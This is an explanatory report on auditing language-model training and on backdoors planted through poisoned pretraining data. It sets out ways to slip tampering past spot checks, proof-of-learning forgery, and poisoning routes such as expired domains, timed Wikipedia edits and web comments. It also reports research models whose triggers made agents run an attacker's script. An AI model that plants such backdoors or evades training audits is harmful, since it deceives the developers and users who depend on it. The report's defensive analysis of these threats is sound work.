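Repeating an entire training run means paying for it again, which for Olmo 3 32B would cost at least \$2.75 million. A spot check costs far less. The developer saves the model's state at intervals during training and publishes a hash of each saved state and each batch of text. A checker then picks a few stretches of the run and replays them to see whether each leads from one recorded state to the next.

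The developer has to publish the hashes before the checker picks which steps to check. Otherwise the developer could do those steps honestly and tamper with the others. To avoid publishing a long list, the developer can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only its root. Building the tree means hashing the items, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any item would change the root. When the checker asks for one item, the developer supplies it along with the other hashes needed to recompute the root. The OPEN-1B run had 80,957 steps, so a tree with one item per step would require 17 of these hashes.

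### What the checker has to see

As in a replay of OPEN-1B, the checker needs the training program with all its settings, but it needs the saved states and the text only for the chosen steps. The developer can keep the rest secret, because the checker sees only hashes of the steps it doesn't replay. But even a small sample reveals some training data and some intermediate weights, so a developer that keeps its data private may refuse. The check could run somewhere that neither side controls alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that the developer and checker agree on a neutral computing cluster that both trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests replaying random samples in a room with no connection to the outside.

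Storage limits how often a developer can save the state of its training run. A saved state usually holds three numbers per weight: the weight and two for the optimizer. At four bytes per number, one saved state of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 384 gigabytes, and a thousand take 384 terabytes. Developers therefore save a state only every hundred or thousand steps, and the checker has to replay a whole interval to check any step inside it.

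### How many steps to replay

Suppose a run has $n$ steps, the developer tampered with $k$ of them, and the checker replays a random fraction $q$, or $m = qn$ steps. The chance that the sample misses every tampered step is

$$\binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\approx(1-q)^k.$$

The table applies this to the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B. The cost assumes 15 minutes per step on one H100, \$2 per GPU-hour, and a saved state for every step.

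| Share replayed | Steps replayed | Cost | 1 bad step escapes | 10 bad steps escape | 100 bad steps escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | \$40 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 810 | \$405 | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 4,048 | \$2,024 | 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 8,096 | \$4,048 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% |

Replaying a sample of the run is a good way to catch a developer that cheated throughout, for example by training on different data than it declared. But to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad step, the checker would have to replay 95% of the run.

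Checking a small share of training steps can miss a backdoor. Souly and others reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant one. A single OPEN-1B step processes 1,152 windows of text, so all 250 documents would fit into one step, and a check of a random 1% of steps would miss them 99% of the time. If the attacker put one document into each of 250 steps, they would avoid detection only 8% of the time. Putting the poison in fewer steps lowers the risk of discovery, but the model may learn the backdoor less firmly or lose it in later training.

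Someone who controls the cluster can insert a backdoor without poisoned documents by fine-tuning a copy of the model separately and swapping it in between two steps. This leaves one false transition in the record. If they do this near the end, little training remains to weaken the backdoor. A checker should therefore always replay the last steps, along with any step in which the weights moved unusually far. That makes a crude swap risky, but an attacker can still spread the change over several ordinary-looking steps.

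Long intervals between saved states make bad steps easier to hide. If a developer saves every 100th step, the checker in effect samples from about 810 intervals rather than 80,957 steps. An attacker can put 100 bad steps into one interval, and a 1% check will miss them 99% of the time, compared with 37% if the checker could sample steps individually.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

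Jia, Yaghini and others introduced proof-of-learning in 2021, originally to let developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer records checkpoints, the batches used between them and the training settings. The checker retrains from one checkpoint to the next and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones. Because honest runs on different hardware differ slightly, the checker accepts any distance below a tolerance.

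The guarantee assumes that forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. In 2022 Zhang and others showed that it can take much less. A forger starts from the finished model and invents a sequence of intermediate checkpoints. For each pair, the forger then makes small changes to some training examples until a step on them leads from one checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance. The record passes although nobody did the training it describes. This is a concern if the developer of the 32-billion-parameter model offers to put together a record now that the model is finished. Hashes published during the run would have left a forger much less freedom to do this.

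*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method, proof-of-training-data, that avoids most of the recomputation. A language model predicts a text unusually well soon after training on it and then partly forgets it. The checker therefore runs the saved checkpoints on the text the developer claims to have used at each stage and looks for this temporary improvement. If the developer trained on other text in place of a large part of the claimed data, the improvement will be missing.

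If a model overfits to the declared text in the declared order, that is evidence that it saw the text, but hardly any evidence that it saw nothing else. *Training Witnesses* reports that checking for this overfitting often fails to detect added data, because the model still overfits to the declared text. A backdoor requires such added data, so the check can miss it.

### OVIG

*Optimistic Verification of AI Training Integrity via Gradient Signals*, or OVIG, is meant for a customer who pays an outside firm to fine-tune an existing model. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, keep the replay but change the comparison. Their argument against proof-of-learning is that one overall distance between two sets of weights can hide a change concentrated in a few of them. The procedure is as follows:

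1. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings and seeds.
2. Before the job begins, someone runs a few hundred or thousand steps honestly on different GPUs and records how much the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used nine Nvidia models and one from AMD. These differences, multiplied by three, become the tolerance, with a separate limit for each of a series of percentiles.
3. The firm trains the model, saves its state every $s$ steps, and posts a Merkle root of the saved states to a blockchain.
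4. Public randomness selects some intervals. A committee replays each one, computes gradients from its own end state and from the firm's, and rejects the interval if the differences exceed any of the limits.

In tests, this check caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, including skipping a tenth of each batch and changing a single input token. Honest work failed at most 1.1% of the time, when Su and colleagues applied limits from one data set to another.

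They also tested an attacker who knows the check's limits. At each step, the attacker adds a small multiple of a second gradient, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The multiple is as large as the check allows. The table gives the share of 100 chosen predictions in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that the attacker flipped.

| Check | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Proof-of-training-data | 86% |
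| Proof-of-learning, comparing after every step | 0% |
| Proof-of-learning, comparing every 400 steps | 31% |
| Proof-of-learning, comparing every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| OVIG, every interval length up to 2,000 steps | 0% |

Proof-of-learning did worse on an image classifier, where 60% of the attacks succeeded even with a comparison after each step. These figures come from OVIG's developers, who built their own simplified versions of the older methods. The attack only flips predictions that the model was already nearly undecided about. It is a fair test of how much tampering a tolerance allows, but nobody tried to plant a behaviour with a trigger.

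Comparing once every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut the evidence the firm must store from 90.6 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. With a five-member committee and 5% of the intervals checked, total computation rose by 14.3%. The job trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights.

The sampling problem remains, and OVIG handles it with money. A run of a million steps has 500 intervals, so a 5% check opens 25. A firm that cheats in only one interval gets away with it 95% of the time, but it loses a deposit if the committee catches it. By Su and colleagues' formula, honest work pays better when the deposit $L$ satisfies

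$$L>\frac{(C_{\text{train}}-C_{\text{dev}})+(1-p)V}{p-\eta}-R.$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{dev}}$ are the costs of honest and dishonest training respectively, $p$ is the chance of getting caught, $V$ is what the cheating is worth to the firm, $\eta$ is the chance of a false alarm and $R$ is the fee. In the paper's small example, a deposit of about \$493 is enough. But suppose a backdoor in a payment system is worth \$1 million to whoever holds it, with $p$ = 5% and $\eta$ = 0.5%. If cheating saves no training costs, the deposit has to be about \$21 million minus the fee. Few firms would post that for a fine-tuning job, and a deposit doesn't deter someone who isn't after money.

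OVIG also assumes that most committee members are honest and that the customer set the limits honestly. It doesn't keep the data private, and it leaves attacks on the optimizer's memory out of scope. It checks only the fine-tuning, so a backdoor already in the starting model would pass.

### Two trainers and a referee

The Gensyn method in *Verde* avoids sampling by having at least two parties do the whole job. If they report the same final hash, the customer accepts the result. If the hashes differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out who is wrong.

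Both trainers keep a hash of the state after every step. The hashes match at the start of the run and differ at the end, so the referee asks both trainers for their hash from the middle. If those match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each question halves the remaining steps, so in a run of 80,957 steps, about 17 questions are enough to find one step that both trainers began in the same state and ended in different states. The referee then searches the operations inside that step in the same way, which takes about 14 more questions if there are 10,000 operations. The referee recomputes the one disputed operation, perhaps a single matrix multiplication, and rejects whichever trainer got it wrong.

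Having several trainers run the same job, with a referee to settle disagreements, catches even a single tampered step as long as at least one trainer is honest. The trainers also have to be independent, since two that collude or run the same corrupted software will agree on a bad result. Honest trainers must get bit-for-bit identical results, or the referee would have to investigate rounding differences as possible cheating. Gensyn's RepOps library is designed for this.

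A company that needs a replacement model would pay at least twice the cost of a single training run. Two runs like Olmo 3 32B's would cost \$5.5 million at Ai2's speed, and more with RepOps's slowdown. This expense can make sense when the company outsources its own training and doesn't trust the contractor. If somebody else has already trained the model, the company would have to pay to repeat the whole run.

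### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* describes a monitoring program that does the spot checks during training, on the developer's machines. At each step, the program records hashes of the text, the weights and the optimizer's memory, before and after the update. It then uses a pseudo-random number computed from that record to decide whether to replay the step immediately, and it replays about 1% of steps. The developer can't tell which steps will be replayed until it has committed to their results. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records later. The buyer receives the chain of records as a certificate and checks it on an ordinary processor.

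Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the monitor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hashes the much smaller product. Most changes to the weights will change the product. Any change that leaves the product the same must alter more than a certain number of weights in every row it touches, so an attacker can't hide a change to just a few weights.

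The monitor added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for a model of 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs. In tests with poisoned data, it detected nearly every attack that was large enough, by published estimates, to plant a backdoor. But the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. Tampering in a single step would still escape a check of 1% of the steps 99% of the time.

The formal guarantee for each step is weaker than that. If someone finds a change that the hashed product misses, the proof counts on the replay to expose it through one randomly chosen weight. The chance of detecting it is then guaranteed to be only

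$$p_{\text{check}}\times\frac{\text{number of altered weights}}{\text{number of weights}}.$$

The check guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance per step of catching an attacker who alters one weight in 10,000, rather than one in a hundred. In practice, this attack looks difficult. The researchers optimized a 100-million-weight model to behave differently on chosen text while trying to keep the hashed product the same, and the check flagged every result.

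The system also assumes that the developer cannot forge the monitor's output, although the monitor runs on the developer's own machines and shares a Python process with the developer's code. To make forgery harder, the monitor is obfuscated, meaning its code is scrambled so that it is hard to alter or to extract its secret keys. *Training Witnesses* calls its reliance on obfuscation an engineering assumption. That assumption seems reasonable for the system's main purpose, stopping researchers from training on test questions, but much less so against a developer who expects to profit from a backdoor. A stricter version would replace the obfuscated monitor with cryptographic proofs, which would take more computation.

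The certificate also doesn't cover the starting weights. If the model was trained from scratch, the buyer can regenerate them from the random seed. But Apertus 1.5 continued from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so a certificate for the later run alone would not rule out a backdoor from the earlier one.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to learn which program is running, a process called remote attestation. If a whole training run took place in such an environment, a buyer could confirm that the declared program ran unchanged, without seeing the data or repeating any of the training. The buyer would have to trust the manufacturer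 and assume that nobody has broken the chip's isolation.

The hardware is not yet widespread. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only the most recent platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support protected training on both the main processor and the GPUs. The older H100, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3, has to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably. The A100 doesn't support protected training. Training language models entirely inside the protected part of an ordinary processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as normal training on a GPU.

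Ge and colleagues propose a compromise for a different problem, proving that a company added the noise it had promised to protect personal data during training. Ordinary GPUs compute the gradients, while the protected processor holds the weights, applies the updates and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work. Training took only 4.4% to 14.9% longer. They designed the sampling to catch a trainer who forges at least 50 steps, because forging fewer gained the trainer little in their experiments. That threshold is too high for backdoors, since an attacker could put a lot of poisoned text into 49 steps.

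They also found that a dishonest GPU can exploit the tolerance for rounding differences by hiding a small change inside it at every step. Their protocol therefore limits the running total of the differences it has tolerated.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines the version for training as a proof that the developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed data set. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof rules out swapping in an unapproved example, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the settings. The proof covers every step, so a developer can't cheat on steps that a checker happens not to sample, and it relies on cryptographic assumptions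 instead of trust in a chip maker. The examples and gradients stay hidden. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure usually has to be disclosed, because the checker has to know which procedure the proof is about.

Making a proof is very expensive because the developer has to rewrite each calculation as equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. These steps used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If full pretraining had the same overhead, a proof for Olmo 3 32B would cost about \$2.75 billion. Checking a proof takes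 seconds at most.

Existing proof systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one that produced the weights. They first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, while the GPUs used floating-point arithmetic, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

One proposed design has the auditor check a sample of training steps. The developer trains deterministically and publishes Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step, while a device that the auditor trusts records the traffic between machines. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer recomputes it on GPUs. A zero-knowledge proof then shows only that the results match the published roots and that a random selection of the multiplications is correct. The estimated overhead is 2% to 10% for a 405-billion-parameter model,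 most of it from deterministic training, which is reported to add 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has built the system, and a proof of concept is expected to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning. Since the auditor challenges only some of the steps, a single bad one could go undetected.

Another kind of proof takes less computation but doesn't check the training process. Xia and colleagues describe one that shows only that a model reaches a claimed loss on text the auditor chooses, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Proving most of the operations in one such audit took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This kind of proof doesn't help detect backdoors, because a backdoored model also does well on ordinary text.

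### Poison in the declared data

These methods, like an exact repetition of the run, can't expose poison that was already in the corpus when the developer hashed it, because training on that corpus is part of what the developer declared. Both of *Verde*'s trainers will produce the same backdoored weights, and a zero-knowledge proof of the training will be valid. The methods also can't expose a malicious data filter in the declared training program.

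A check has some chance of catching a dishonest employee who slips extra examples into a batch during the run, but no chance if the employee adds them to the data before training starts.

A record of the training run can still help after someone else discovers poisoned data. The monitor in *Training Witnesses* stores a hash of every short window of text used in training. If researchers later identify poisoned web pages, the buyer can hash those pages and look for matches in the certificate, even if the developer never published its data. The search finds only exact copies, so rewording a page would hide it.

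## Vetting the training data, and whether the trust problem only moves there

A company that trains its own 32-billion-parameter model no longer depends on the original developer's weights, code or staff. But it still needs trillions of tokens of text, nearly all of it written by strangers. A sceptic can therefore object that the company has only exchanged trust in one developer for trust in millions of authors, any of whom may have written a page to plant a backdoor.

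The company can't vet the training data by reading it all. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on nearly six trillion tokens, or about 4.5 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 34,000 years. A thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years, and at \$20 an hour they would cost \$6 billion, compared with \$2.75 million for the GPUs.

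### How poisoned text gets into a corpus

Some public data sets are only lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the content separately, so it can change after the maintainer makes the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten such data sets, all of images. Some of the listed domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different content. For \$60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

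The researchers bought a few lapsed addresses for each data set and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. On their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a picture they had chosen in advance. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed addresses this way and found none.

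Carlini and colleagues' other attack targets text from Wikipedia, which developers usually take from the site's official snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. The researchers could predict that time to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles. The median for the other languages they checked was 8.2%. They didn't edit anything themselves, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

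Wikipedia is now a tiny part of most training corpora, at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection that Ai2 assembled for Olmo 3. About 97% of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much poison could get in through public comments, which let people put text on pages they don't own. They simulated this on copies of archived pages and multiplied three shares:

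$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

The first is the share of pages that have a comment section. The second is the share of planted comments that remain after a program extracts the page's text, and the third is the share of those that pass Ai2's filters. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,500 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also tested advertisements, but these don't reach the training text because a crawler that saves a page's text doesn't capture them.

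### How much poison it takes

Poisoned training data can change a model's behaviour even after further training on clean data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots. The chatbots still wrote gibberish in response to a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. They also repeated their own instructions on command, which could leak private information. Even without a trigger, they favoured one product or one false claim over another. A backdoor meant to make them answer harmful requests did not survive. The gibberish backdoor still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

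Larger training corpora may not be safer from poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. Most researchers had described poison as a share of the data, which suggested that an attacker would need to supply more text for a larger corpus. The study trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. A person could read them in 21 hours, but would first have to find them in the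 corpus.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for two other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate.

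The main criticism of the 250-document result is that it covers only a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than those at the frontier. The 32-billion-parameter model is also more than twice the size of the largest one tested. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

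Tests of more harmful behaviours in 2026 needed more poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3-4B so that a trigger makes it use outside tools without the user noticing. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

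*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the payment company's situation. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of that text. They then used clean data to train each model to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's address, which would give the attacker control of the machine.

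One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. For 92.7% of requests with such a path, the finished 4-billion-parameter model ran the script at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. It never ran the script on a standard set of ordinary requests, and it scored as well on general tests as a model trained without poison. The trigger worked even with file paths that did not appear in the poisoned text, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the victim's file names.

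A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, succeeding on 10.5% of requests in 32 attempts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it succeeded on 1.4%, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably make a model write gibberish. That amount of poison therefore rarely makes a model run a particular command. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file-path trigger with smaller amounts, so the minimum for it is unknown.

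The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of requests with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. Souly and colleagues found no such difference. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, and found that the larger model kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning: under 15% with 709 million weights, compared with about 40% with 65 million. These experiments differ too much to predict what the company should expect at 32 billion weights. None of them shows that poisoned web pages can make a model write subtly insecure code tailored to each program, which would be the worst outcome for a payment system. Hu and colleagues leave this question open.

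### Whether retraining still helps

Buying the third-party model wouldn't avoid the risk of poisoned web pages, because its developer almost certainly trained it on web text too, so this risk isn't a decisive objection to retraining. A buyer has to trust the developer as well as the people who write web pages, while a company that retrains has to trust those people and its own staff and suppliers.

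There are two exceptions. The developer may have filtered its data better than the company would. And if the company uses a well-known public corpus, attackers can study it in advance, as Carlini and colleagues did with published lists of web addresses.

A malicious developer can also fine-tune a model on as many poisoned examples as it likes, test whether the backdoor works, and try again if it doesn't, whereas a malicious author on the web has one attempt and no way to test the result. Retrying helps because the outcome depends partly on luck. When Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds, the final success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. *SilentCall* also reports that, near the minimum number of examples, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the seed.

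Supporters of retraining add that data is easier to check than weights. The company can record a hash of its corpus to detect later changes, share the corpus with others and search it. An attacker who poisons data has to act first, as Souly and colleagues note, and defenders can then study the data for as long as they like. If somebody later discovers a poisoned page, the company can search its corpus for it, which the buyer of a model with unpublished data normally can't do.

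This advantage is real but limited, because a search works only if someone knows what to look for. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poisoned documents were ordinary-looking technical notes that stated the hidden rule as a fact. Imitations of chatbot conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format, worked far less well. Hashes don't expose such documents, and thousands of people can use a corpus without any of them having examined it for backdoors.

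Finding poisoned documents after training also doesn't remove the backdoor from the model. The company would have to train again, for another \$2.75 million or more, or continue training on clean text and hope that the backdoor fades. If the poisoned documents were spread throughout the run, the only clean checkpoints to go back to would be the very earliest ones.

Retraining therefore removes the risk from the developer but leaves the risk from web data roughly unchanged. The company can reduce that risk by vetting the training data, which it can do only because it controls that data.

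### Choosing and fixing the sources

The company should start by asking who could have written to each source. A textbook has a few named authors and an editor, but anyone can add to a page with an open comment section. The company could drop such pages, which would have removed only 3.4% of web pages in the sample that Graf and colleagues examined. This would close off one route, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has a website.

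A site's good reputation is only a partial guide, since the address may have a new owner. An older snapshot is safer in one respect, because fewer attackers will have written its pages with the company or its suppliers in mind. But a model trained only on old text won't know recent versions of programming libraries, so it would be worse at writing payment software.

Once the company has chosen its sources, it should store the text itself, record a hash of every file, and never download a page again from a list of addresses. Hashing about 24 terabytes takes little time compared with training. Some data sets now include hashes that their maintainers computed when they collected the content, and six of the data sets that Carlini and colleagues studied added them after hearing about the attack. Rejecting downloads that don't match the hashes keeps out later changes, but it also discards a lot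 of harmless material. Of the 3.3 million images in an older data set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Most of the other images still online had changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing.

Wikipedia's maintainers would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undo if they took a snapshot, waited a day and then applied the corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime, according to Carlini and colleagues. With a five-minute delay they would catch about half. The company could do the same by comparing its snapshot with a later one. Waiting doesn't help with Common Crawl, because it has no editors who review changes.

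Freezing the data also guards against tampering by the company's own staff. Filtering and deduplication can be deterministic, so a second team can rebuild the corpus from the original files and compare hashes. This would expose documents an employee added during processing, but not a bad source an employee chose at the start.

### Deduplication and quality filters

Developers delete repeated text mainly because it wastes computing time and makes models memorise it. This deduplication also stops an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times, but not one who varies the wording. Hu and colleagues had a language model write each poisoned document on a different combination of topic and style. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived.

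Quality filters remove pages that look like spam, machine-generated lists or broken text. They aren't designed to recognise poison, and well-written poison can score higher than the average web page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of the classifier used to filter DCLM, a widely used web corpus, on text from Poison Fountain, which is meant to corrupt models that train on it. The classifier would keep 42.6% of this text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the raw crawl.

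The same study ran published collections of poisoned data and their clean counterparts through several sets of filters, and the shares that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One collection came from TrojanPuzzle, an attack on models that suggest code, which is close to what the payment company fears. The pass rate for its poisoned files was at most 3.3 points lower than for the clean ones.

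Filters work better against strange text. A perplexity filter removes passages that a language model predicts very poorly, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to catch some gibberish attacks. But they think poison that repeats a prompt or promotes a product would pass most filters, because it is normal English. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that a perplexity filter reduced the survival of product reviews with a rare trigger word by 3.4 points, but that the published text pipelines don't use one.

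Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived. Rewriting also fills the corpus with another model's text, as with Marin. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that such text can carry poison that persists even when defenders know exactly how the attack works.

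Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If an extra filter removes a share $r$ of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to place $1/(1-r)$ times as many. The table applies this factor to the estimate for public comments, which already includes Ai2's standard filters. The number of documents needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. About 250 were enough to produce gibberish, 2,500 had a faint effect on an agent's commands, and 500,000 made the file-path backdoor work reliably.

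| Poison that the extra filter removes | Pages to try for 250 documents | For 2,500 documents | For 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | 1.9 million | 380 million |
| 90% | 1.9 million | 19 million | 3.8 billion |
| 99% | 19 million | 190 million | 38 billion |

These numbers are rough. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so an attacker might need more comments. Nobody has shown that 500,000 documents would still be enough in a corpus 55 times the size of the one in the experiment. The table suggests that a filter that catches 90% of poison is worth having, but no published filter comes close to that against poison written to look normal. An attacker with their own websites also wouldn't face the same odds as one who depends on comments.

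### Searching for anomalies

Anomaly detectors look for documents that differ from the rest, so they can be used without knowing what kind of attack to expect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary maths exercises. The researchers tried three detectors in several configurations, as well as a language model that judged each example for safety and relevance. Most configurations found none of the poison, although it made up nearly 2% of the data, a far larger share than it would in a pretraining corpus.

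Looking for groups of related documents seems more promising, because an attacker has to repeat the same association many times for the model to learn it. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to collections of images and captions. It suppressed many of the 19 attacks tested without an estimate of how much of the data was poisoned. But it can also delete data from a clean collection, and attackers who know the method may be able to evade it. Its developers don't claim that every pattern it finds is malicious.

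A language model could examine every document in the corpus. Reading text takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training on it. At the speed of Ai2's code, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 260,000 GPU-hours, or \$520,000, to read 5.5 trillion tokens. A smaller model would cost less but probably miss more. The company would have to trust either model, which is awkward if the model comes from the kind of developer the company was trying to avoid.

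Human readers can help only if something points them to the right documents. Ten people reading full-time for a year would cover about 400 million tokens, or 0.007% of the corpus. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents and they chose what to read at random, they would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one.

The company does have one advantage over someone who vets data for the general public, because it knows which words its own programmers will use. It can search the corpus for its name, its products, its web addresses and the less common software libraries in its payment system, and have people read every document that mentions them. If the attacker had used the company's name as a trigger, as in the file-path experiment, this search would probably find the poison. Searching for instructions that download and run a script would also be worthwhile, though many legitimate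 installation guides contain them too. Such searches would miss a common trigger such as "Current year: 2024", because too many harmless pages contain similar phrases.

### Licensed and curated corpora

The company could also use a smaller collection so that it has to trust fewer people. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus that its developers say is the largest made only of openly licensed text. They trained two seven-billion-weight models on it, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, and report that these are comparable to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

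The comparison holds the amount of text constant, but openly licensed text is scarce. At four bytes per token, eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens before filtering, while Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion. The rule of thumb that Souly and colleagues followed, 20 tokens per weight, requires only 640 billion tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model, but current developers use far more. A company limited to this text would have to train on fewer tokens than Ai2 did or repeat the text about three times, and its model would probably be weaker than Olmo 3 in either case.

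An open licence helps security in one way, by letting the maintainers lawfully distribute the text itself and not just a list of addresses, so everyone can download, hash and examine the same files. But it isn't evidence that an author is honest. Wikipedia is openly licensed, and so is a great deal of code that anyone could have uploaded. The Common Pile contains text selected for its legal status, so the company would still have to review the sources and decide which to keep.

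For a payment system, a sensible compromise might be to pretrain on the licensed corpus, add code from projects whose maintainers the company can identify, and add filtered web text only if the model is too weak without it. The company could check its fine-tuning data much more carefully. If it used 20,000 examples of 500 words each, one person could read them all in about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. If the minimum of 750 poisoned examples in *SilentCall* is any guide, an attacker would need to corrupt about one example in 27, so a reader who knew what insecure payment code looks like would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

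## Keeping the lower layers and retraining the upper ones

A company with vetted data but without \$2.75 million for a full run may want to reuse part of the third-party model. A language model's layers form a stack, in which each layer works on the numbers that the layer below it produced. In a partial retraining, the company keeps the bottom of the stack and replaces the top:

1. Copy the first $k$ layers of the third-party model and freeze them, so that training can't change their weights.
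2. Fill the layers above with the company's own random numbers.
3. Train the new layers on vetted data. Every token still passes through the frozen layers on its way up.

The company can then unfreeze the old layers and train the whole network for a while longer.

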